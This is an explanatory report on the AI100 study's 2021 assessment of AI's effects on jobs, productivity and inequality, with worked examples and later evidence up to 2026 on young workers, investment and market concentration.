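# The AI100 2021 report on AI's economic effects and public attitudes to AI

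## The AI100 study and what its first report expected

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that recruits a panel of experts about every five years to assess the state of AI and its influence on people and society. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014, and the organizers intend the series to run for at least a century. Three reports have appeared. The first was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The second, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), answered fourteen questions, including how AI had affected economic life and how public feeling about it had changed.

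The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of twelve, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the news site The Next Web. The panel addressed the same twelve standing questions as the previous panel and added two "deep dives", according to the seminar notice in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026).

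Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, had the idea for the series. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the main American scientific society for AI, he gathered researchers to discuss where the field was heading and what legal and ethical problems it might cause. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a program lasting a hundred years. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, call this long horizon the project's most novel aspect. Barbara Grosz chaired the project's first standing committee, the body that sets the questions and picks the chair of each panel, and Peter Stone chaired the panel that wrote the 2016 report.

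The study is repeated every five years so that its reports can be compared. One report can describe AI at one moment, but Horvitz argued that showing a trend takes at least two. The AI Index, a separate publication that began as an offshoot of AI100, provides yearly figures.

The committee had expected to have several years to prepare the first report, but AI attracted so much public attention within months of the launch that the committee shortened the schedule. Seventeen people worked out their topics in online sessions, drafted most of the text in one long day at a conference in February 2016, and published the report in September. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the group less varied in geography and discipline than they had wanted. They also say that its members deliberately gave little weight to views they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. The 2016 forecasts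 are therefore moderate partly by design, which matters when later events seem to confirm them.

### Jobs, gains and the "open mind" in 2016

In the two pages headed "Employment and Workplace", the 2016 panel wrote that AI would probably have a profound effect on work in future, but that its current effect was hard to assess. A major recession, China's entry into the world economy and a great deal of non-AI software had all affected employment over the previous fifteen years. In the United States, output and productivity had kept growing since the 1990s, while median income stagnated and a smaller fraction of the population had jobs. The panel did not attribute this pattern to AI. It noted that digital technology in general had so far hurt workers in the skilled middle, such as travel agents, more than those at the bottom or the top.

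The 2016 panel's central forecast was that AI would replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term. For example, software that extracts information from legal documents had already automated parts of what first-year lawyers do, but most of a lawyer's work remained. But the panel thought AI was "poised" to replace taxi and truck drivers. It also expected new kinds of work to appear, though it noted that these are harder to imagine than the jobs likely to disappear. It expected the change to be gradual and thought it highly unlikely that machines would take over all human work within a single generation.

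The 2016 report concluded that AI effectively makes everyone richer, because it does work that once required human labor and so lowers the cost of many goods and services. It described the common framing of AI as a threat to jobs as unfortunate, and attributed it to lost jobs being easier to notice than small gains spread over millions of buyers. But it also warned that, without offsetting policies, the gains could go to a small group at the top. Many middle-aged workers had already lost well-paid jobs, and the social standing that went with them, to factory automation, and an even larger fraction of the workforce might in the long run lose "cognitive" jobs the same way. As owning intellectual capital came to matter more than labor, a majority of citizens might find that their work no longer paid for an acceptable standard of living.

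These two claims can both be true, but only with deliberate action. Cheap goods are of limited use to a household whose income has fallen further than prices. The 2016 panel recognized this and held that the response would have to be political as well as economic. In the short term, it looked to education, retraining and the invention of new products. For the longer term, it raised the possibility of better public services for everyone or a guaranteed basic income. It said the debate about how to share the proceeds of AI should start immediately.

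The employment pages contain no estimate of jobs lost or created and no end date for the "near term", although the report as a whole looked ahead to 2030. A reader in 2021 or 2026 can check the forecast's direction and rough pace of change but can't really score it. Few large job losses by 2021 would fit the forecast, but so would a fair range of other outcomes. According to a footnote, gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, also does a poor job of capturing the value of many digital goods, so people might become better off while the measured economy appeared to shrink.

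The other starting point was a hope that the public would be open to AI. According to the executive summary of AI100's 2016 report, if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and hinder work on making it safe. Approached "with a more open mind", AI could transform life for the better within decades. The authors attributed much of the fear to films and novels. They found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and warned that misunderstandings could feed opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone.

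The 2016 report also called for vigorous debate and put part of the burden on developers, saying that people should be able to understand AI systems and that developers should not promise more than the systems can do. It predicted that conspicuous mistakes could produce a backlash, and that crashes of self-driving cars would draw more attention than those of human drivers even if they were rarer. It also expected younger and older generations to come to see AI's influence differently. Still, that passage of the summary presents public suspicion as the main danger and says much less about whether the suspicion might be reasonable. The 2021 panel returned to trust in its notes on the 2016 text, which it printed as an appendix.

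### Who wrote the 2021 answers, and how

After criticism of the first report, the standing committee changed the method for the second. In 2019 it funded two preparatory workshops, chosen from more than a hundred proposals. One dealt with AI predictions about people's behavior, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other with AI in the care of people who need help. Each workshop led to one question for the panel. The committee added twelve standing questions, so called because it hoped later panels would answer them again. Standing question 6 covers how public sentiment towards AI has evolved and how to inform and educate the public, and standing question 11 covers how AI has affected socioeconomic relationships. Each answer is about four pages long.

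Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the panel of seventeen. It began work in the fall of 2020 and published in September 2021. Its members never met in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They came from computer science, engineering, law, political science, policy, sociology and economics. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a release from the Stanford institute that hosts the project, Littman described the group as almost half social scientists. Most members worked at universities, and Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI each employed one.

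The LinkedIn member was Guy Berger, a labor economist. He may have written the answer on jobs and inequality, but nothing in the report confirms it. AI100 does not attach members' names to individual answers, and the whole panel stands behind each one. The acknowledgments thank Peter Stone, by then chair of the standing committee, for negotiating solutions to the "not-uncommon differences of opinion" among contributors, and the committee for comments on everything from tone to the choice of single words. A mild phrase in the final text may therefore reflect a shared view or a compromise, and an outsider cannot tell which.

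Some of the same people were also involved in both of the first two reports. Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sat on both panels. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who had helped write the 2016 report, sat on the committee that commissioned and commented on its successor. This overlap helps with consistency, but it also means that the 2021 report's assessment of the 2016 forecasts is not wholly independent.

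The report is an expert synthesis. The panel read published work and formed a view, without running a survey or collecting data of its own. Its sources are mixed. The chapter on technical advances, for example, cites research papers and the AI Index, but also newspaper stories and a Twitter post in which the creator of a well-known image-recognition program explained why he had given it up. The strength of a claim in the report therefore depends on the work it cites and on the panel's own judgment. In the preface, AI100 emphasizes that judgment, promising an "insider's" perspective from people who build AI or study its influence for a living. That perspective is valuable on what AI systems can do, but less so on national labor markets or public attitudes, where someone who designs algorithms has no special insight and readers must rely mostly on the cited statistics.

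The 2021 report also had a wider scope. The 2016 panel considered only a typical North American city because, as Grosz and Stone explain, it had too little time to do justice to the variety of cities and cultures around the world. For 2021 the committee asked about people and societies worldwide, with particular attention to uses that affect individual lives, such as loan approvals, criminal sentencing and healthcare. The two reports are hard to compare because the first looked forward fifteen years across eight areas of city life, while standing questions 6 and 11 are mainly about what has already happened worldwide. Neither question had a formal answer in 2016, so a like-for-like comparison would use the 2021 and 2026 reports.

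### The two answers and the terms behind them

AI100's panel answered standing question 11 by saying that AI had not so far caused large aggregate economic effects, perhaps because its use was still confined to narrow parts of the economy. AI had also played a very small role in rising inequality, most of which came before firms made significant commercial use of it. Globalization, the business cycle and the pandemic had all mattered far more. The panel warned that firms might adopt AI simply to shift gains to their owners, in which case inequality could grow without any sign of it in productivity figures. It saw no evidence of this yet, but thought it worth watching closely.

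*Productivity* is output per unit of input, most often per hour worked. A bakery that makes 800 loaves in 80 hours of labor has a productivity of ten loaves an hour. If a better oven raises the count to 880 in the same hours, productivity rises by 10 percent. An *aggregate effect* is one large enough to show in the figures for a whole economy. If AI doubled the output of an industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only 1 percent, which is easy to miss among a year's ordinary ups and downs. AI could therefore drastically change a few parts of the economy without having an aggregate effect.

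The *labor share* is the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. If a firm earns $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, its labor share is 60 percent. Suppose the firm then uses software to weaken its workers' bargaining position, so that the same people work the same hours and make the same goods for $50 in wages. The labor share falls to 50 percent, while productivity stays the same. The panel was warning about this case, which anyone who followed only productivity statistics would miss.

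In answer to standing question 6, AI100's panel said that AI had become more prominent in public discussion over the previous few years, and that more nuanced views, which treat AI as a human responsibility, were growing. The panel thought media coverage still exaggerated AI's potential, both for good and for harm, but had helped make people aware of bias in AI systems, their lack of transparency and accountability, and the possibility that automation would add to inequality. It called these concerns legitimate, a noticeably different tone from 2016, and advised researchers to talk with the public as well as educate it.

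To find out how opinion has changed, pollsters have to put the same question to comparable samples on at least two dates. In a *cross-sectional survey*, they question a sample of people only once. This lets them compare groups on that date, and might show that 30-year-olds trust AI more than 60-year-olds do. By itself, it cannot show whether trust has risen or fallen, or whether today's 30-year-olds will feel the same at 60.

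## Statistics on jobs, productivity and inequality

### Slow hiring and slow productivity after 2009

AI100's panel thought people were wrong to blame AI for the shortage of jobs after the recession of 2008–2009, mainly because of the figures on productivity. Unemployment in North America and Western Europe had risen to its highest level in decades, and it came down slowly. Many people blamed AI because it was advancing quickly in the same years, and self-driving cars seemed about to put large numbers of drivers out of work.

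Slow job growth could mean that machines are taking over work or that the economy is barely growing, and job figures alone can't distinguish the two. Output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so output growth is roughly growth in hours plus growth in output per hour. Suppose hours grow by only 0.5 percent a year in both country A and country B. In country A, output grows by 3 percent, so output per hour must be growing by about 2.5 percent. Firms there are producing much more with hardly any extra labor, as they would if machines were taking over the work. In country B, output grows by 1.5 percent and output per hour by only about 1 percent, and firms hire few people because the economy is barely growing.

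The 2010s looked like country B, with productivity growing exceptionally slowly in the United States and many other countries, and GDP growing slowly too. The panel concluded that job growth was weak because economic growth was weak. It accepted that there were precedents for suspecting technology, since the recoveries that began in 1991 and 2001 had also started with few new jobs, which observers later linked to innovation.

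Employment then recovered further than many commentators had expected. By early 2020, just before the pandemic, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was the highest since 2001 in the United States and since at least 2005 in Western Europe. The panel called worries about widespread disruption of the world's labor market "premature".

These figures are good evidence against the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment, but they can't rule out smaller effects. Automation might have raised productivity in a few industries while something else held it down in the rest. High employment in 2020 also doesn't show what employment would have been without AI. National totals can hide severe local losses. If an occupation with a million workers lost a fifth of them, the 200,000 lost jobs would be 0.125 percent of a workforce of 160 million. Ordinary hiring in other occupations could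 offset that loss within months.

The American employment figure also leaves out everyone under 25, which matters because the clearest signs of trouble since 2022 concern workers aged 22 to 25.

### AI's part in rising inequality

The panel gave two reasons for thinking that AI had played a very small role in inequality. The more important one was that inequality arguably began to increase in the 1980s, and AI cannot have caused an increase that happened before firms were using it. Economists still disagree about how much of the increase to attribute to globalization, austerity, deregulation, technology in general or changing social norms.

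The panel also pointed to other causes in the 2010s, when some firms did use AI. Weak demand early in the decade held down wages, particularly those of less educated workers. When people did lose jobs to technology, that technology was not necessarily AI. The panel gave the example of the camera phone, which wiped out the photography company Kodak.

The argument from timing is hard to dispute, but it applies only to the total rise in inequality. Suppose an index of inequality rose by ten points between 1980 and 2010 and by one more point in the 2010s. Even if AI caused all of that last point, it would account for only one-eleventh of the total rise. AI might still have been the main cause of the change in inequality during the 2010s. For that decade, the panel judged other forces to be larger than AI but did not estimate AI's own contribution, and it described the evidence as mixed. The timing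 argument also weakens every year, because the period in which AI could have had an effect keeps growing.

### How large AI was in 2020

The panel gave two measures to show that AI was still a small part of the economy. Even in the industries and US states where AI job postings were most common, they made up only 1 to 3 percent of all postings. Global corporate investment in AI was $68 billion in 2020, equal to about 1.7 percent of gross private investment in the United States alone, which was almost $4 trillion.

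The job figures match data from Burning Glass Technologies, an analytics firm that collected job advertisements from more than 45,000 websites and counted those that listed skills such as machine learning. In 2020 the information industry had the highest share of AI postings, at 2.8 percent. The District of Columbia had a higher share than any state, at 1.9 percent. The panel called such postings an imperfect proxy. They measure demand for people with AI skills, but a call center that buys a chatbot and stops hiring agents may never advertise an AI job.

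The 1.7 percent is a rough indication of scale and not AI's share of investment, because the two figures behind it measure different things. The $68 billion is the money that went into AI companies worldwide through private funding, public share offerings, minority stakes and acquisitions. Acquisitions made up more than half of it, including the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment. The $4 trillion is spending within the United States on new buildings, equipment, software and similar assets. National accounts leave out the price of acquisitions because they change a company's owner without creating anything new. American investment also includes work that the $68 billion does not cover, such as a retailer's own staff writing an AI program to forecast sales.

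The total for 2020 has also changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $221.9 billion in its chart of corporate AI investment, over three times the number the panel used. With that figure, the ratio would be between 5 and 6 percent, which is higher but still small.

Stanford HAI puts AI investment in 2025 at $581.7 billion, 2.6 times the revised total for 2020. Comparing it with the panel's figure of $68 billion would wrongly suggest that investment had grown more than eightfold. The share of US job postings in which employers asked for AI skills also rose, to 2.6 percent in 2025. It was 13.2 percent in the information sector and 5.3 percent in finance and insurance. The comparison of job postings with 2020 is approximate because the firm that now supplies the data has revised its older counts.

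AI is also used in much more of the economy than it was in 2021. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI, 70 percent of organizations used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in at least one business function. Many of them may not use it much, however. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

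### Young workers since ChatGPT

In its annotations on the 2016 report, the panel also wrote that large-scale economic disruption from AI was not yet evident and would probably take many years, if it happened at all. It did not say how many. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the 2021 report came out, and many economists measure changes in employment from that date.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any one time. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model. An earlier study had used GPT-4 to produce the exposure ratings.

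They found no widespread job losses among workers of all ages combined. Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, 89 remained at the end, compared with 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the others. The reported shortfall of 19 percent is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110. Roughly half of the gap thus comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

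The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It appeared mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Base pay did not show a similar change.

Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 percent and then 16 percent. These are not comparable with the 19 percent because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure behind the 19 percent, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025.

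A widely quoted figure on software developers comes from the same research. Stanford HAI reports that by September 2025 the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by close to 20 percent from its 2022 peak. (The highlights at the start of the chapter date the fall from 2024, which looks like a mistake.) The figure shows how large the fall was in one occupation, but it doesn't independently confirm the payroll study.

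### Disputes about the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and say they have not estimated what AI caused. They caution that employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and that the gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. They add that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and that their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

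They answer some of these objections. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to about their relative position before the pandemic, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms. The point about education is harder to settle. Language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that formal education provides, so controlling for education might remove either a rival explanation or part of AI's own effect.

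Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) summarizes several other studies that found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, and found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment. This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no general loss of jobs. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of junior hires had fallen in exposed occupations, but that exposure to remote work could explain the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree, because the gap they found remains after they control for remote work.

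In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing junior workers, firms that encourage its use should be the ones cutting back. However, staff may use AI without encouragement, and a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat the age gap as a measure of AI's effect.

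Timing is a problem too. In a study that Stanford HAI summarizes, Frank and colleagues found from LinkedIn profiles and unemployment insurance records that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose data Stanford HAI reproduces, found that unemployment rose less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025) than among the least exposed (0.94 points). But surveys normally classify unemployed people by their last job. Graduates who have never been hired have no last job, so this comparison could easily miss a slowdown in entry-level hiring.

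All of these studies depend on estimates of which occupations AI can affect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that these estimates differ, and that the most exposed occupations may change as AI does.

It is fairly well established that young workers in exposed occupations are doing poorly. The pattern appears in the ADP records and in Denmark, and Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a sharp fall in junior employment in a study of 285,000 American firms, again because of slower hiring. It is much less clear how much of the decline is due to AI.

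### Missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, suggests a larger effect. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report's main result is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that the trend predicted but employers never created. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

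A shortfall of 1.5 million is close to 1 percent of American employment. If AI caused most of it, that would be the kind of aggregate effect the 2021 panel did not find. However, the estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate, which it might not have. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, some companies that blame layoffs on AI seem to be cutting staff because they hired too many people during the pandemic or want to free up cash to invest in AI. The same over-hiring could explain part of a fall that began in 2023. But human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are easier to see in hiring that firms avoid than in layoffs, which fits the Burning Glass Institute's account.

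The white-collar employment figures and the payroll study use different categories and starting dates, which may help explain why the former show a decline while the latter found 4 percent growth even in the most exposed occupations. The payroll study also includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, which tend to grow faster than average, so its total may be somewhat too high. The public dashboard built on ADP data has recently shown weaker totals. Fortune (2026) reports that employment fell by 0.2 percent in the most exposed occupations in the year to April 2026 and grew by 0.1 percent in the least exposed. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, but they do show that the fall in employment among young workers has little effect on the overall figures.

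### Productivity in 2025 and the 2026 panel's answer

The 2021 panel tested for automation by checking whether productivity grew quickly while hiring was weak. This pattern was absent in the 2010s but appeared in 2025, at least in the United States, so the American economy now looks more like country A in the example above. Stanford HAI puts US productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson thinks this may be the beginning of the upward part of a productivity J-curve.

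This does not show that AI is the cause. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They also describe its labor market effects as small and somewhat mixed. In the 2010s, slow productivity growth was a good reason to doubt that automation was destroying jobs on a large scale. Fast growth makes automation a possible explanation again, but other things can raise productivity too.

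The 2026 panel reached a conclusion close to that of 2021. According to Constantin, it found that AI's economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel also found that investment in AI was supporting parts of the American economy. Both findings can be true because a new data center adds to a country's output while people are building it, even if the AI that runs there never earns back the cost.

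Smith lists twelve key takeaways from the 2026 report, and none is about employment or wages. The closest is that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development. Software development also has one of the steepest falls in jobs for young people in the payroll data, but a fall of that size in one age group of one occupation would hardly show up in the macroeconomic data.

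## Economic theory and historical comparison

### Redistribution without growth

The 2021 panel lacked direct data on some of the most important questions about AI and income, so it relied on economic reasoning and comparisons with earlier technologies. It used this kind of reasoning to support its warning that firms might use AI simply to shift gains to their owners.

AI100's panel described the economy as a pie that new technology usually makes bigger, even if some people end up with smaller slices. In this case, firms would only divide it differently. The panel compared this with the tax cuts and deregulation of recent decades, which it believed had raised growth slightly at best and had mostly benefited people with high incomes and wealth.

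Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, and workers receive 60 and owners 40. Firms then adopt AI that lets them pay less for the same work, and the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent. Workers' pay falls by 5/60, or about 8 percent, and owners' income rises by 5/40, or 12.5 percent, while productivity stays the same. Workers could break even with the smaller share if output grew by about 9 percent, because 55 percent of 109 is roughly 60.

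The panel did not explain how firms would do this, but its footnote cites a newspaper article about British companies using AI to monitor their staff. An employer who can see how hard everyone is working has less reason to pay extra to keep people motivated.

This possibility creates a problem for the panel's argument. The panel doubted that AI was eliminating jobs mainly because productivity had grown slowly in the 2010s, but in the example, workers lose 8 percent of their pay with no change in the productivity figures.

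The panel's conclusion about jobs mostly holds, because replacing workers on a national scale should normally raise output per hour. Output per hour might not rise if the displaced workers moved into much less productive jobs and lowered the average, but the high employment of early 2020 would still be evidence against mass unemployment.

The conclusion about inequality is weaker. The argument from timing still holds for the earlier increase, but slow productivity growth does not show whether AI was shifting income during the 2010s. To find out, economists would need to compare pay and profits at firms that adopted AI with those at similar firms that did not. The national labor share alone would not settle the question, since the American share had been falling since about 2000, before AI was in wide commercial use. The panel wrote that no evidence of such a shift was "yet apparent" and cited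 no figures, but it did not claim that economists had looked for the shift and ruled it out.

Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports on 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. An analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found that their profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat. If these companies were using AI to cut pay and keeping the savings, their margins should have risen. But the savings could be going to AI suppliers. A company that cuts its wage bill by $5 million and spends $5 million on AI services makes the same profit as before, while its workers have less. Any gain to owners would then appear at the technology firms, which the analysis excludes.

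### The productivity J-curve

The panel also had to explain why such a promising technology had so little visible effect. It cited a 2017 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who considered four possibilities: the hopes are false, the statistics miss the gains, a few firms capture the gains and waste resources competing for them, or the gains take time to arrive. They favored the last, and their productivity J-curve is meant to explain why the delay would show up in the statistics as weak growth.

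Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the fact that a technology with many uses requires a lot of other investment. A company that buys AI software may also have to train its staff, reorganize departments and clean up its records. This work will benefit the company for years, as a new building would, but national accounts often include only the hours people spend on it, not the lasting asset they create.

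Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 units in 100 hours, or 10 an hour. The company adopts AI, and for a year the staff spend 10 of those hours on training. They make only 900 units, so measured productivity falls to 9 an hour, although the company now has a better-trained workforce. The next year they spend all 100 hours on production and make 1,050 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 17 percent, from 9 to 10.5 an hour, but the real improvement on the starting point is 5 percent. The statistics therefore understate the company's progress at first and overstate it later.

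Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data on computer hardware and software. They estimated that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. This estimate is for computing in general, not AI. If the gap had built up evenly over forty years, it would have added a little less than 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. With that correction, growth in the 2010s would be somewhat higher but still slow. The J-curve therefore does not overturn the panel's argument that firms were not replacing workers on a massive scale.

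The theory is difficult to test while a technology is new, because one that will eventually bring economic gains can look the same in its early years as one that never will. Economists can try to estimate the hidden investment, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did by comparing companies' market values with the assets on their books. But these estimates could be misleading if share prices are inflated, which is a real concern with AI.

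The J-curve is also a reason for caution about the faster American productivity growth of 2025. If AI did contribute, some of the measured improvement could be a delayed return on earlier spending not counted in the statistics. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks but calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed".

### Electricity, computers and earlier fears

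The panel supported its expectation of a long delay by noting that electricity and the first wave of information technology both took decades to have a noticeable effect on economic data. The usual explanation for electricity's delay, popularized by the economic historian Paul David, is that many factory owners first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, once owners had put a separate motor on each machine and could arrange the factory around the work. Computers spread through American offices in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

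These cases show that a technology can be important for decades before it affects national statistics, so the weak figures of the 2010s did not prove that AI would never matter much. But they cannot show that AI will follow the same path. People remember electricity and computers because they succeeded, and successes alone cannot show how often promising technologies fail. The panel's annotations mention one failure, the Segway, an electric scooter that its makers expected to change cities and that went out of production in 2020.

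Historical precedents are an even poorer guide to timing. A company can start using an AI service over the internet without rebuilding a factory, so adoption should be faster than it was for electric motors. But reorganizing work and deciding whom to trust with what may still take years. The panel expected self-driving cars to spread gradually, like flat-screen televisions, rather than as quickly as smartphones.

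The panel also noted that people have long feared labor-saving technology. The Roman emperor Vespasian refused to use a more productive building method because of its effect on work, the Luddites destroyed textile machinery in early nineteenth-century England, and experts in the 1960s warned that automation could devastate American employment. Employment later grew, which is a good reason to be skeptical of predictions that work will run out. But that growth did little to help the English hand-loom weavers, whose trade collapsed even as the country grew richer.

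### Data and market power

AI could also shift income by making a few companies more powerful. Under the data-monopoly argument, a company with more data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data, until competitors can't catch up. The company can then charge customers more, pay suppliers less and, if it is one of few employers in its field, hold down wages.

The panel took seriously the idea that data helps explain the dominance of big technology firms, but noted that market power had also grown in industries as different as airlines and cable television. It concluded that data was at most one factor in the growing concentration of wealth and power, though it could become more important as AI spread.

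The reply is a good answer to the claim that data causes concentration in general. It is a weaker answer to the original claim about technology firms, since airlines could have become concentrated through mergers and search engines through data. Judging the original claim would require knowing how much a company's product improves with more data and whether competitors can get similar data elsewhere, and the panel did not examine either question.

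By 2026 the concern had broadened beyond data to include the cost of building AI. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel found that computing power for the most advanced models had become too expensive and that new high-quality data was running short. Both favor companies that already have money and data. But the panel expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and smaller models, which could make it easier for others to compete.

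The 2026 report attributes more than 15 percent of the US stock market's gains in 2025 to Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. This shows how concentrated the financial gains have been, but share prices reflect investors' expectations and do not measure monopoly profits. In the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, also discusses the growing concentration of AI power.

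A financial crash would not necessarily reverse the trend. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that the dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first, and compares this with the railroads. After the financial panic of 1893, many American railroads went bankrupt, and financiers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into larger systems. A similar consolidation in AI could increase market power even if much of the investment in AI turned out to be a mistake.

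### Acemoglu's case for greater concern

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the essay *Harms of AI* in August 2021, a month before the panel's report. He gave much more weight than the panel did to the danger that firms would automate too much, but conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial. He and the panel therefore disagreed mostly about how to act under uncertainty.

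Automation can be excessive even when every firm makes a sensible decision. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in a job that software could do for $49,000. The firm saves $1,000 by switching, but if the best job the worker can then find produces and pays only $35,000, the worker loses $15,000. Society has spent $49,000 on software to free up labor worth $35,000, so it is $14,000 worse off. The panel's test for automation would not detect the problem, because the worker still has a job and productivity has not risen.

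The example depends on the worker's old job paying more than the worker could earn elsewhere, which is common but far from universal. If the next job paid $50,000, society would gain the $1,000. Acemoglu similarly argued that employers may invest too much in monitoring, because the pay they save is a gain to them but only a transfer for society as a whole.

Acemoglu attributed these harms to the way companies and governments were developing and using AI, not to AI itself, and proposed regulation and policies to redirect research, for example toward tools that make workers more useful. More competition might not be enough, because competing firms could all face the same incentive to automate. The panel put more emphasis on sharing the proceeds afterwards. To redirect research, governments have to make hard judgments in advance about which uses of AI will help workers. Sharing the proceeds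 doesn't require those judgments, but it does little for people who value the job itself.

The evidence since then is mixed for both views. Young people's employment has weakened mostly in occupations where AI does tasks for people, which fits Acemoglu's concern, but the cause is still disputed. Productivity growth in 2025 fits less well with automation that brings little gain.

### Four expectations and a basic income

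The panel thought the pandemic might speed up the adoption of AI, because executives had told the World Economic Forum that they intended to automate more. But similar worries about automation during the previous economic expansion had not come true, and the panel found little hard evidence of faster automation across the economy.

The report also expected aging populations to offset some of AI's effect on jobs. Workforces in some Western countries were already shrinking, and AI might fill gaps left by retirees. This is plausible for the total number of workers, but retirees are experienced, while the decline in hiring since 2022 has mainly affected beginners. A firm that stops training juniors could later find it harder to replace the people who retire.

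Third, the panel expected change to be slow and uneven, so that growing industries could hire people who lost work in shrinking ones. It called a strong labor market a useful insurance policy against lasting unemployment. Finally, it accepted that AI might increase inequality and eventually cause mass unemployment. Even if jobs remained plentiful, those that weren't automated might be mostly low-paid service work.

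These expectations are hedged enough that few outcomes would contradict them, so they are more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast.

The panel argued that if AI's gains were large, governments would have the means to share them fairly. Western governments had used social policy and regulation to deal with similar problems in the mid-twentieth century, but had been more reluctant to do so since the 1970s. The panel suggested that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, could play a significant role. It considered this less disorganized than existing benefits, and thought it would be costly in an economy that depends on human labor but could become affordable in a much richer one.

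If national income is 100 and the payments cost 15, the government needs 15 percent of income to fund them. If income doubles and the payments stay the same, it needs 7.5 percent. If AI redistributes income without increasing the total, the government still needs 15 percent. It could tax back the 5 units that owners gained, but that would be a political fight over a fixed amount, and the panel's own history of policy since the 1970s gives little reason to expect workers to win it.

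### What the panel left out about work

According to an annotation on the 2016 report, the 2021 report does not cover employment and the workplace "beyond its relevance to economics". It therefore says little about how AI changes the experience of a job, including who sets the pace, how closely managers watch workers, whether workers can challenge a decision made by software, and how predictable the hours are. The panel did have relevant expertise, since two of its members, Ifeoma Ajunwa and Karen Levy, study workplace surveillance.

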